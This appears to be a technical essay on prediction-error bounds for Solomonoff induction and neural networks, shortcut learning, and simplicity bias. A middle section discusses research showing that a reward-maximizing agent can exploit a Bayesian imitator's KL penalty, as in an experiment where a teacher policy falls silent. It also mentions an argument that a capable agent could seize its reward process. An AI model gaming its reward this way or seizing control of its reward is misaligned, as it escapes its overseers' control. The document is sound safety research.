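Suppose some K-bit program, the true rule, always gives the correct answer with certainty. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities that the predictor gives to the correct answers, one input after another. Their product is the probability that the whole mixture of programs gave to the full list of correct answers. The true rule has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ and gives that list a probability of 1, so it contributes 2⁻ᴷ by itself:

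q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ ≥ 2⁻ᴷ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log₂(1/q₁) + log₂(1/q₂) + … + log₂(1/qₙ) ≤ K.

The left side is the predictor's total log loss in bits. Giving the correct answer a probability of ½ or less costs at least one bit, so the predictor can do that at most K times, whether it faces a thousand inputs or a trillion. (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 errors per bit.)

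Sometimes even the true rule gives only probabilities, as a weather forecast does, so every predictor has some loss. The bound then limits the expected excess loss, which is the loss beyond that of the true rule. Solomonoff's original theorem was about squared errors in the probabilities, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes it as the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

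The derivation assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so the inequality holds even if an opponent chooses each input after studying the predictor's earlier answers. Chernov and Hutter (2005), in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that the bound applies unchanged to classification, and Bushnaq works through that version in detail. If a manufacturer switches its road-sign reader to a thermal camera halfway through, the bound still holds as long as K is the length of a rule that reads both kinds of image. The predictor must also receive the correct answer after each prediction.

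### From programs to networks

No algorithm can carry out Solomonoff prediction exactly, so Bushnaq first limits the programs' length, memory and running time. The true rule may not run within those limits, so the bound is stated relative to any program that does. The predictor's total loss is at most that program's loss plus the program's length in bits.

All the programs in this version have the same length and the same prior probability, but simple functions still get more total probability because more programs compute them. If programs are 100 bits long, a 20-bit program can be followed by any 80 bits without changing what it does. That gives 2⁸⁰ copies among 2¹⁰⁰ programs, with a total prior probability of 2⁻²⁰. Similarly, if a function needs only some of a network's weights, the others can vary, so many weight settings compute the same function.

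For networks, Bushnaq starts with a uniform prior over a box of possible weight settings and picks any one network as a reference. The matching region consists of the settings whose networks give every answer nearly the same probability as the reference does, on every possible input. "Nearly" means that the logarithms of the probabilities differ by at most a tolerance ε. Then, over any n examples,

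total loss ≤ loss of the reference + nε + log₂(volume of the box / volume of the matching region).

The proof follows the one for programs. The matching region's share of the box replaces the weight 2⁻ᴷ, and each network in the region does at most ε bits worse than the reference on each example.

Suppose 100,000 weights affect the reference network's answers, and each can vary over 1/1,024 of its range within the matching region. Each weight then contributes 10 bits, so the volume term is a million bits. With ε = 0.01 and a billion examples, the tolerance term adds another 10 million. Allowing each weight only a tenth as much variation adds about 332,000 bits to the volume term, but if ε shrinks in proportion, the tolerance term falls to one million. The best ε therefore depends on the number of examples.

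### Why the match has to cover all possible inputs

Singular learning theory uses a similar volume, but there a network counts as a match if it does well on average over the training distribution. A network that agrees with the reference except on long requests in Icelandic would still count as a match if the training distribution contained no such requests. Without an assumption about the inputs, the proof requires agreement on every possible input, however rare in training.

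The stricter test makes the matching region smaller and the bound larger. Suppose another 20,000 weights affect only the answers for thermal pictures. Averaging over ordinary pictures lets those weights take any value, but requiring agreement on all pictures constrains them, which adds 200,000 bits at the same precision. Bushnaq points out that developers can leave out inputs they are sure will never occur, such as pictures above a certain brightness. It is not yet known how much the stricter test increases the bound for real networks. Bushnaq suggests trying to measure this by sampling weight settings around a trained solution.

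It is also unclear how closely networks resemble programs. Bushnaq offers two conjectures:

- A bounded computer can predict about as well as Bayesian learning on a network, at the extra cost of describing the network's architecture.
- Bayesian learning on a network can predict about as well as a bounded computer, at the extra cost of describing the computer inside the network.

Bushnaq thinks something like the first is true, because a computer can simulate a network. The second is probably false for arbitrary architectures. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can in principle simulate a computer, but Bushnaq tried and failed to prove this. The proof is difficult because a network's unused parts are still partly constrained. A spare neuron stays inactive only under certain parameter settings, so a short program has fewer equivalent copies in a network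 than on a computer. If this increased the effective length of every program by half, a million-bit rule would have a budget of 1.5 million.

The forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* objects that a related bound is informative only if the network's own prior suits the problems people face. The same objection applies to this bound. If the networks that behave well on all inputs occupy only 2^(−10⁹) of the box, the bound still holds but allows a billion bits of loss.

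### Spending the budget on one rare input

These bounds limit the learner's total loss but not how much of it can come from one input, which is a problem for someone worried about a single rare input.

For the chatbot that is meant to refuse requests about weapons unless they come from a museum, suppose the plain filter takes 10 bits and the museum exception another 15, so K = 25. After a million requests with none from a museum, the plain filter is still 2¹⁵ (32,768) times as probable as the true rule. When a museum then asks about a weapon, the learner may give the correct answer a probability of only about 1 in 33,000. That is a loss of 15 bits, which is within the bound. The correction rules out the plain filter, and the learner should handle requests from museums well from then on.

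Even if a learner's total log loss is bounded by 25 bits, it can make a confident error on the first unusual input. If the bound is a million bits, it can make over 33,000 errors in which it gives the correct answer a probability of one in a billion, since each adds about 30 bits to the loss.

The long-run results are compatible with this. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the predictor's error on a deterministic sequence falls below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. The remaining steps could be the ones with unusual inputs. Chernov and Hutter say that Solomonoff's predictor is too general to allow useful statements about its accuracy at particular steps. This fits Hutter's finding that the probability it assigns to a surprise jumps at simple step numbers.

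Chernov and Hutter improve the bound for a learner that has already seen some data. Roughly, the future loss is at most the information about the true rule that is missing from the data, plus the complexity of the number of observations. In their example, the same picture appears repeatedly. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels of random colours takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. Chernov and Hutter's bound allows only a small constant loss after the first copy, because that copy contains all the information needed to predict the rest.

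This helps little with the museum. A million ordinary requests contain no information about how to treat one, so the learner still lacks the 15 bits for the exception. Developers could calculate a Bayesian learner's remaining loss by subtracting the loss measured so far from K, but only if they knew K, which depends on the right answers to cases they may never have considered.

For a single input, the proof guarantees only that the learner gives the correct answer at least as much probability as the posterior gives the true rule. This guarantee is weak if training leaves most of the posterior probability on functions that follow the true rule with exceptions.

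### Frozen networks and gradient descent

The learner loses at most 15 bits on museum requests because it updates after its mistake, but most deployed networks have fixed weights. Suppose the company stops training before the first museum request, and museum requests about weapons later make up 1% of the total. The frozen learner can lose 15 bits on every one of them. After a million requests, that could mean 10,000 wrong answers and a loss of 150,000 bits, while a learner that keeps updating would lose at most 25 bits. Retraining every week on corrected mistakes would limit the damage to about a week's worth of museum requests.

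Freezing a learner does less harm if the inputs arrive in random order, because future inputs then resemble past ones. The average loss over n inputs is at most K/n bits, so a learner frozen at a random point should do about as well on the next input. But this argument assumes that all inputs come from a single distribution, an assumption Solomonoff's bound avoids.

Like a PAC-Bayes bound, this bound applies to a weighted average over networks, so a company that deploys a single network could still draw one that is wrong about museums every time.

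A more basic problem is that real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Bayes' rule. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a debate between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry argues that SGD finds solutions it can reach through a series of small improvements, and that the solution with the highest Bayesian probability often isn't among them. Bushnaq agrees, and describes the comparison with Solomonoff prediction as a simplified first approximation.

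Their example is a parity task, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain features are "yes", and the learner has to work out which features count. With 40 features, it takes about 40 bits to specify which ones count, so a Bayesian learner would make only a few dozen errors before it got everything right. A person could solve the problem with linear algebra. Networks trained with SGD have difficulty because a partly correct choice of features predicts no better than guessing, so they can't find the right features by gradual improvement.

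*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues instead that gradient descent is similar enough to Bayesian sampling for the difference not to matter much. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues support this for the functions that small networks commonly learn on familiar kinds of images, but don't establish it for unusual inputs. Bushnaq's proof assumes that networks near the reference get their full share of the probability, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the trained network if SGD rarely reaches them.

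### When an agent exploits what the imitator can't rule out

The probability that a Bayesian learner still assigns to unwanted behaviour may be too small to matter when we sample from the learner, but it becomes more serious if another system searches for that behaviour.

Developers typically train a language model to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high reward. The reward never captures exactly what they want. To keep the model from over-optimizing it, they often add a penalty based on the KL divergence between the new policy (the model's rule for choosing actions after RL) and the base policy (that of the original model). Actions to which the base policy assigns a very low probability then incur a large penalty.

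In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this protection is unreliable when the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. The KL divergence between two policies depends on their order. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, and the imitator, which hasn't seen the person in this situation, gives it a 0.1% chance. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.0014 bits, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that also presses the button 0.1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never presses it.

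Their main theorem concerns an unprecedented event E, such as the first request of 2027. Once E occurs, for any level of expected utility below the maximum, there is a policy that exceeds that level and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most

K(E) + K(U) + K(s) + d.

Here U is the utility function the agent maximizes, for example its total reward, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The search also needs a number s, which is the chosen utility level multiplied by the probability the imitator's mixture assigned to the history so far. One can often adjust the utility level to keep s simple.

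Like Hutter's, the proof adds an exception to every program in the mixture, which makes the program pursue the utility function once E happens. Data from before E can't make the altered programs less probable relative to the originals. If the additions take 50 bits, the imitator gives the altered programs at least about one part in 10¹⁵ of its probability. Sampling from the imitator would almost never produce that behaviour, but an RL agent with a budget of 50 bits could adopt it with certainty.

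More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This may be less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because the events in the proof are moments when a simply described number of time steps has passed, and the simplest one ahead could be so distant that no real system would last until then. But nearer events, such as the start of a new year, are still simple enough to worry about.

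Cohen and colleagues take the claim that high utility is harmful from earlier work, and the theorem doesn't establish it. The earlier work argues that a very capable agent could get the most reward by seizing control of the process that provides it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in a real language model, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. The RL agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model rated the sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent received more reward the more positive they were. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward.

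The agent had a strict KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, instead of the usual fixed penalty. With 20 nats, it used much of the budget early in the conversation to make the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and continued silence added almost no KL divergence because Mixtral by then assigned it a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time.

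With a divergence budget of 10 nats, an agent can make certain an event that has a 1 in 22,000 chance under the base policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's divergence from Mixtral understated how far it had moved from human behaviour.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and mostly preferred the policy that RL had changed less:

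| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total budget, empty lines became more frequent for the 20-nat agent and stayed about as frequent for the other agent. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little reassurance, since the agent can use divergence once to switch behaviour and then keep the new behaviour.

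The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its simplicity doesn't come from being the best way to earn reward, so they haven't confirmed that reward-seeking policies tend to be simple. No unprecedented event triggered the change either. Language models also tend to continue any repetitive pattern, so they might give silence a high probability even if they don't give one to other simple misbehaviour.

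### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability given by any model in the set. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 70% and 30%, the imitator takes them with probabilities of 70% and 10%. With the remaining 20% probability, it asks the person for help.

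As long as the set contains the true model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent that stays close to the imitator is then at least as close to the person, and it cannot take an action the person would never take. A model is in the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all more probable models. For the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ, α must be less than δ times the true model's prior weight.

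If the person follows the museum rule, which has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁵, and the developers want 99% confidence, α has to be below about 3 in 10 billion. After a million ordinary requests, the set would include both the plain filter and the museum rule, so the imitator would ask for help with the first museum request instead of making a confident error. It would also ask about requests affected by almost any other exception of up to about 31 bits that the data hadn't ruled out. For a realistic model of a person, α would have to be far smaller, and the imitator might need help very often at first. It would need help less often over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. But nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

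*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent with a different kind of pessimism. The agent maximizes expected reward without a KL penalty. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Under this prior, after a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. Whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which could be a person or another AI system.

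The exceptions that make Solomonoff prediction unreliable in new situations are useful here because they can trigger a handover to the mentor. Suppose L is a million, and a new situation matches a 15-bit exception after which every reward is −L. At a probability of 1 in 32,768, this exception lowers the expected value from about 1 to about −29, so the mentor takes over. A 40-bit exception would make almost no difference. The size of L therefore determines roughly how simple a novelty must be to trigger the handover.

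Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the agent's own optimizing never causes an event with a short description unless a mentor has caused it before. The guarantee needs safe mentors, and it doesn't cover a harmful action that takes a long description to distinguish from earlier safe ones.

The agent also hands control to mentors at random, less and less often, to learn from them. With the schedule in the performance theorem, and an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion. The full agent is uncomputable, like Solomonoff prediction. Its caution depends on the probabilities it assigns to unfamiliar events, and any practical version would have to approximate those.

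## Whether the simplest function that fits is the intended one

Even a learner that always finds the simplest function that fits its training data can be untrustworthy, because its designers may have wanted a different function. The usual cause is a shortcut, a simple rule that works on the training data but fails when an accidental correlation in the data no longer holds. If nearly every photograph of a bird in the training set has sky behind it, "blue background means bird" is a shortcut. A network that learns it will do well on similar photographs but miss a bird on a lawn.

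A simplicity bias works against exceptions, which usually make a good rule longer, but a stronger bias makes shortcuts more likely because they are shorter than the intended rule. For example, the plain filter becomes a shortcut once the designers want the chatbot to help museums.

Occam bounds show that a short rule is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, but they don't rule out shortcuts. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits to describe. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules are shorter, and a rule unrelated to the labels has a chance of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of matching 10,000 yes/no labels, so almost certainly none of the shorter rules fits by luck. A shortcut fits because of how somebody collected the data, so it will also fit the next 10,000 examples from the same source.

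### Digits joined to photographs

The best-known demonstration is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Each picture had two halves, a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always appeared with a car in one class, and a one with a truck in the other. Either half was enough to classify nearly every picture, and a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% of them right.

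They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures, then tested them on pictures in which either the digit or the photograph was chosen at random. They scored the networks by AUC, which measures how well a network's outputs separate the two classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. With random photographs, every network still scored 1.00. With random digits, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.54, and two other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result. As far as this test could detect, the networks did not use the photographs.

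*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that the network's answers matched the digit about 99% of the time. Longer training didn't make the network use the photographs more.

Nothing in the images makes the photograph the right half to use. A designer who wanted to recognize vehicles would have the same training data as one who wanted to read digits, and both would get the same network, which suits only the designer who wanted to read digits.

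The network's confidence wouldn't reveal the problem either. A zero joined to a truck produces nearly the same output as a zero joined to a car, although the two halves now belong to different classes. Shah and colleagues point out that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's outputs may therefore fail.

They also made artificial data with 50 features to control how simple each rule was. One feature separates the two classes with a single threshold. Each of the other 49 needs several thresholds, because the classes alternate along its range in five or seven bands. Networks used only the single-threshold feature, even when there were 249 banded ones. When the simple feature was removed, the same kinds of network learned the banded ones and classified every example correctly. The researchers also proved that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer leads to the same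 preference on a simplified version of the data.

The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. In another version, the simple feature carried almost no information for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. The banded features were still always right, but networks trained on 40,000 examples did not use them and scored about 95% on new examples.

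These networks fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples, so they must have memorized the labels of many ambiguous ones. Memorizing 4,000 labels takes up to 4,000 bits, at one bit per label. Because the researchers had rotated the data, locating a banded feature takes 50 numbers. At ten bits for each of these numbers and each threshold, a rule based on that feature would need perhaps 600 bits. The networks therefore seem to have learned the more complex function, as measured by description length. Training favored the rule that gradient descent finds quickly, which often, but not always, has a short description.

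The appendices to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* report that networks still relied on the simple feature when the researchers changed the optimizer, the activation function, the size of the starting weights and the amount of regularization. Voting among several networks didn't help either, because they all made the same mistakes. When the simple feature was ambiguous for half of the examples, a vote among ten networks was right 75% of the time, no better than a single network.

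The starting point did make some difference. Networks that had already learned to use the banded features still relied on them, though less, after the simple feature became available, and began to use the simple one too. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which usually learn a specialized task only after long training on other data.

### How completely the network ignores the harder half

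A later experiment suggests that networks can learn something about the harder half but make little use of it. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) used ten classes instead of two, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. One part of the network processed the digit, another processed the photograph, and a final layer combined their outputs. To test one half alone, the researchers replaced the features from the other half with their average.

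| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both halves | 99.8% |
| Digit alone | 97.4% |
| Photograph alone | 51.9% |
| Photograph alone, final layer retrained with random digits | 65.1% |
| Photograph alone, whole network trained with random digits | 88.5% |

At 51.9%, the network was clearly using the photographs to some extent. But an averaged digit doesn't contradict the photograph, whereas a random digit usually does. A network could use the photograph when the digit is uninformative and still follow the digit whenever the two disagree. Having a separate part for photographs may also have led the network to learn more about them.

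Retraining only the final layer raised the accuracy to 65.1%, so the network had learned more about the photographs than its original final layer used. The researchers also tried a training penalty that pushes the final layer to preserve enough information to reconstruct the features it receives. Using this penalty and training the earlier layers further raised the accuracy on photographs alone to 68.1%, without using any pictures with random digits. That was still well below the 88.5% the network could reach when it had to rely on the photographs.

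### Training networks to differ from one another

If one network takes the shortcut, a developer could train many and force them to use different rules. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tried this on collages of four pictures: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. In the training data, each picture indicated the correct answer. For each test, the researchers randomized all the pictures except one.

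They first trained 32 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and repeated this five times. All the networks used the digit, and none did better than chance when only another block was informative. A developer who retrained this classifier 32 times would see the copies agree and might wrongly conclude that only one rule fit the data.

They then added a penalty for similarity. A network's input gradient describes how strongly its answer depends on each part of the input, and the penalty for two networks is the dot product of their gradients, added up over the training examples. In an invented case with two blocks, gradients of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give

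0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If the second network relied mainly on the other block, with a gradient of (0.1, 0.9), the penalty would be only 0.18. Each network must still fit the training data, so the penalty pushes them towards different rules that all fit.

| Informative block | Best of 32 ordinary networks | Best of 96 diverse networks | Network trained with only this block informative |
|---|---|---|---|
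| Digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Between them, the diverse networks found all four rules, with each network usually specializing in one block. The gains on more realistic pictures were much smaller. One data set shows people doing six activities, each in a typical place during training (climbing on rock, for example) and in a different place in the test (climbing on ice). The accuracy of the best of 64 networks rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. On a set of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, with one style left out of training, the best network's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

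Teney and colleagues picked the best network by its score on the unfamiliar test pictures, so these figures are upper limits for a developer who has to choose without those pictures. They stress that this choice always needs information from outside the training set. The climbing pictures and their labels, for example, would suit the task of recognizing places just as well as that of recognizing activities. The extra information could be a few labelled examples from the new setting, or an expert's judgment about which parts of the picture should matter. The developer has no such examples for an input nobody anticipated, but disagreement among the networks could still be a reason to ask a person.

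Teney and colleagues also argue that shortcuts should become more common as people train networks on harder tasks. When the intended rule is more complex, there are more rules simpler than it, so more of them can happen to fit the training data. Some researchers in language processing go further and treat every simple correlation in a data set as probably spurious, which is nearly the opposite of assuming that the simplest fit is the intended one. Teney and colleagues think this heuristic can be useful but can't hold for every task.

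### When the simplest fit is the intended one

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for the premise in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*. They trained a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to draw circles from a three-bit label. The bits set, in order, the background (light or dark), the circle's colour (blue or red) and its size (large or small).

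The 200,000 training pictures covered only four of the eight combinations, labelled 000, 001, 010 and 100. The researchers then asked the model for the other four, 011, 101, 110 and 111, and it drew all of them correctly. It could have fitted the training pictures equally well while drawing something else for those labels.

To compare the intended function with such alternatives, the researchers used a smaller network that should return the three numbers it is given. After training on 400 examples near the four familiar combinations, it also gave the right outputs near the other four. They then trained more than a hundred networks to behave correctly near the familiar combinations and wrongly near the others. Some had to return random points, some one of the other combinations, and some the three numbers fully or partly flipped. These networks consistently had larger weights, measured by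 the sum of their squares.

The training combinations favoured the intended rule. Four points that don't lie in one plane determine a linear function of three numbers (with a constant term), and 000, 001, 010 and 100 are four such points. Returning the input unchanged is therefore the only linear rule that fits. The training set also varies each attribute on its own, so the diffusion model can learn which bit controls which attribute. If every red circle had been small and every blue one large, a model that used the size bit to choose the colour would have fitted just as well.

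In the digit experiment, the two features were perfectly correlated during training, a difference in the data that probably explains much of the contrast between the two results. The comparison of weights also covered only alternatives that were more complicated by construction. None was a shortcut, so the experiment couldn't have found a shortcut with smaller weights than the intended function.

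Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about how quickly a learner finds the intended function. The learner minimizes

average training loss + λ × R,

where R is a chosen measure of complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights, and λ determines how much complexity counts. The theorem assumes that among all the settings of the weights that are best on the training distribution, the true one has the lowest R. This is the premise in mathematical form. The theorem therefore doesn't support the premise, but it does say how much data a learner needs if the premise holds.

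Whether the simplest function that fits is the intended one depends on the simplicity gap, the difference in R between the true function and its nearest rival. If the gap is fixed and positive, the excess loss on the new inputs shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. A smaller gap makes learning harder, because part of the bound is proportional to one over the gap squared.

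When rivals can be arbitrarily close in simplicity to the true function, the rate is slower, roughly

1 / n^(1 − 2/(3τ)).

τ, which must be at least 9, describes how close a rival's weights must be to the true weights when the two have similar complexity. At τ = 9, the exponent is about 0.93, so a tenfold reduction in the loss takes about 12 times as much data.

The condition behind this slower rate looks too strong for the case it is meant to cover. At τ = 9, a rival whose R is higher by 0.1 must be within 0.1⁹, or a billionth, of the true weights. If R is the sum of squared weights, a move that small can change R by 0.1 only if the weights have a norm of about 50 million. For smaller differences in R, the norm would have to be even larger. A continuous family of good fits that includes the true one therefore seems to violate the condition. The result for a fixed gap doesn't have this problem.

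Both results also concern a learner that explicitly minimizes the sum of loss and complexity, so the theorem doesn't cover a network trained with plain SGD.

### How the amount of data changes the preferred rule

A single account can explain both the digits and the circles. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a rule and the extra information needed to recover the labels from the rule's predictions. This extra information takes as many bits as the rule's total log loss.

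Some labels are partly random, and the bits for that randomness are the same for every rule. Leaving them out, the learner prefers the rule with the lowest value of

bits for the rule + N × excess bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data, so a cheap but inaccurate rule can win at first and lose later.

Suppose a network has to distinguish stop signs from other road signs in pictures from several cities. The shortcut is to answer "stop" if the sign is red. The robust rule is to read the lettering. The third rule is also to read the lettering, but when the sign is hard to read, to infer the city from the surroundings and take into account how common stop signs are there.

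| Rule | Bits for the rule | Excess bits per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 100,000 examples | Total for 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.30 | **400** | 30,100 | 300,100 |
| Lettering | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | **6,000** | 51,000 |
| Lettering and city | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | **20,000** |

The lettering rule takes 900 more bits to encode than the colour rule and saves 0.25 bits per example, so it takes over after 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The city rule takes another 19,000 bits and saves a further 0.05 bits per example, so it takes over after 380,000. Marty and colleagues call the range between those two points a robustness window. Beyond that window, the network is more accurate in the cities it was trained on, but its guesses about hard-to-read signs in a new city could be badly wrong.

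There may be no number of examples at which the lettering rule gives the shortest total description. If the city rule took only 1,100 bits, it would overtake the colour rule after about 3,300 examples, before the lettering rule could.

Rare inputs can greatly delay the start of the window. Suppose the colour rule fails only on red advertising signs, which appear in one picture in 10 million, and each failure adds 10 bits. The failures then add an average of a millionth of a bit per picture, so the lettering rule, which takes 900 more bits to specify, gives a shorter total description only after 900 million pictures. If red advertising signs never occur in training, the colour rule's total stays shorter however many pictures there are.

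This also explains the results for digits and circles. In the pictures with two halves, the digit is easier to learn than the photograph and at least as accurate a predictor, so no amount of the same data would make the network rely on the photograph instead. With the circles, the intended rule is already the simplest one that fits, so there is no shortcut that more data would need to correct. Emergent misalignment fits this account if behaving badly in general is simpler than behaving badly on one subject.

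### Testing the predicted switching points

Marty and colleagues tested the account on the task of deciding whether a coloured handwritten digit is below 5. The pictures came from two artificial environments. In one, digits labelled "below 5" were green and the others were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the test of shortcuts, three quarters of the pictures came from the first environment. Colour therefore gave the right answer for 75% of the pictures, and the shape of the digit gave it for all of them. As predicted, networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

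To test the upper end of the window, the researchers made the environments equally common, so colour alone was useless. They flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the shape rule to 85% accuracy. Each image also had a column of pixels along its right edge containing one of 50 random patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and combine it with the colour to work out the label. Networks relied on shape with moderate amounts of data and switched to the patterns when they had more.

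To predict where the switches would occur, the researchers needed a number of bits for each rule. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the excess loss on new examples until the network had finished learning. For example, if the loss on successive examples were 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and then always 0.1 bits, the rule would cost

0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6 bits.

A rule is therefore cheap if a network learns it from few examples.

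They repeated the tests with different amounts of noise and different numbers of patterns. More noise in the colours made networks stop relying on colour and switch to the patterns sooner, while more patterns delayed the switch. Across all configurations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

That is impressive, but the prediction and the observation both came from the same kind of network. The result shows that we can predict which of several available features a network will use from how quickly it learns each one separately. It doesn't show that networks minimize description length in any ordinary programming language. This may explain why the networks memorized thousands of ambiguous labels when a 600-bit rule was available. If a network needs many thousands of examples to learn a banded feature, that feature is complex by Marty and colleagues'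 measure, even if a programmer could describe it in a few lines. Different architectures learn at different speeds, so a feature's complexity by this measure should also depend on the architecture, as the strength of the simplicity bias does.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, because estimating the costs requires training many networks from scratch. The researchers tested the two ends of the window in separate experiments, so no single setup went through all three phases. The switches were also gradual. Networks near a switching point used both features, whereas the theory compares rules that each use only one type of feature.

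The upper end of the window is the more awkward one for developers, because it means that more data can make a network less reliable in new environments. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes be a safeguard. But a developer would need to know where the window ends, and a smaller training set would contain even fewer rare inputs. More varied training environments seem a better option against simple shortcuts, because they make the shortcuts less accurate on the training data, so the network switches to the robust rule sooner. Training on other data first could also help, because it can make the robust rule easier to learn.

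### Inputs far from all the training data

The rules discussed so far give different outputs on inputs similar to the training data. On inputs far from that data, a network's design can make it follow a simple pattern, whether or not its designers intended it.

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, so along any straight line its output eventually becomes linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, the output along any direction from the origin quickly becomes close to linear once the input leaves the range of the training data.

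A small hand-made network shows the effect:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + 2 × ReLU(x − 2).

This function matches x² exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Above 2 it is the straight line 5x − 6, so at x = 10 it gives 44, while x² is 100. If the correct function had also been 5x − 6 above 2, the same network would have been right for every x above 2.

Experiments in the same work found that such networks extrapolate linear functions well across many training settings. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that the training data must be sufficiently diverse for this, and that the networks don't extrapolate most nonlinear functions. It also reports that the output of a network using GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU, kept moving away on both sides instead of leveling off on one. A single GELU neuron is nearly linear in one direction and nearly zero in the other. The network presumably behaves differently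 because it contains neurons that point in both directions.

For a classifier, linear growth can produce unjustified confidence. Suppose a network's score for "stop sign" is 2 points higher than its score for "other sign", which gives a probability of 88%. If the difference grows in proportion to distance, an input twice as far out has a difference of 4 points and a probability of 98%. At ten times the distance, the difference is 20 points and the probability is almost 100%, even though no training example is nearby. *Exactness at Inference* cites a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their data.

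*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's output often approaches a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant tends to be close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction the network could make without using the input. For a network that predicts a quantity and is trained on squared error, that is the average of the training answers. For a classifier trained on log loss, it is the share of each category in the training data. This pattern is consistent with an earlier finding by Hendrycks and Gimpel, cited in the paper, that classifiers tend to be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs.

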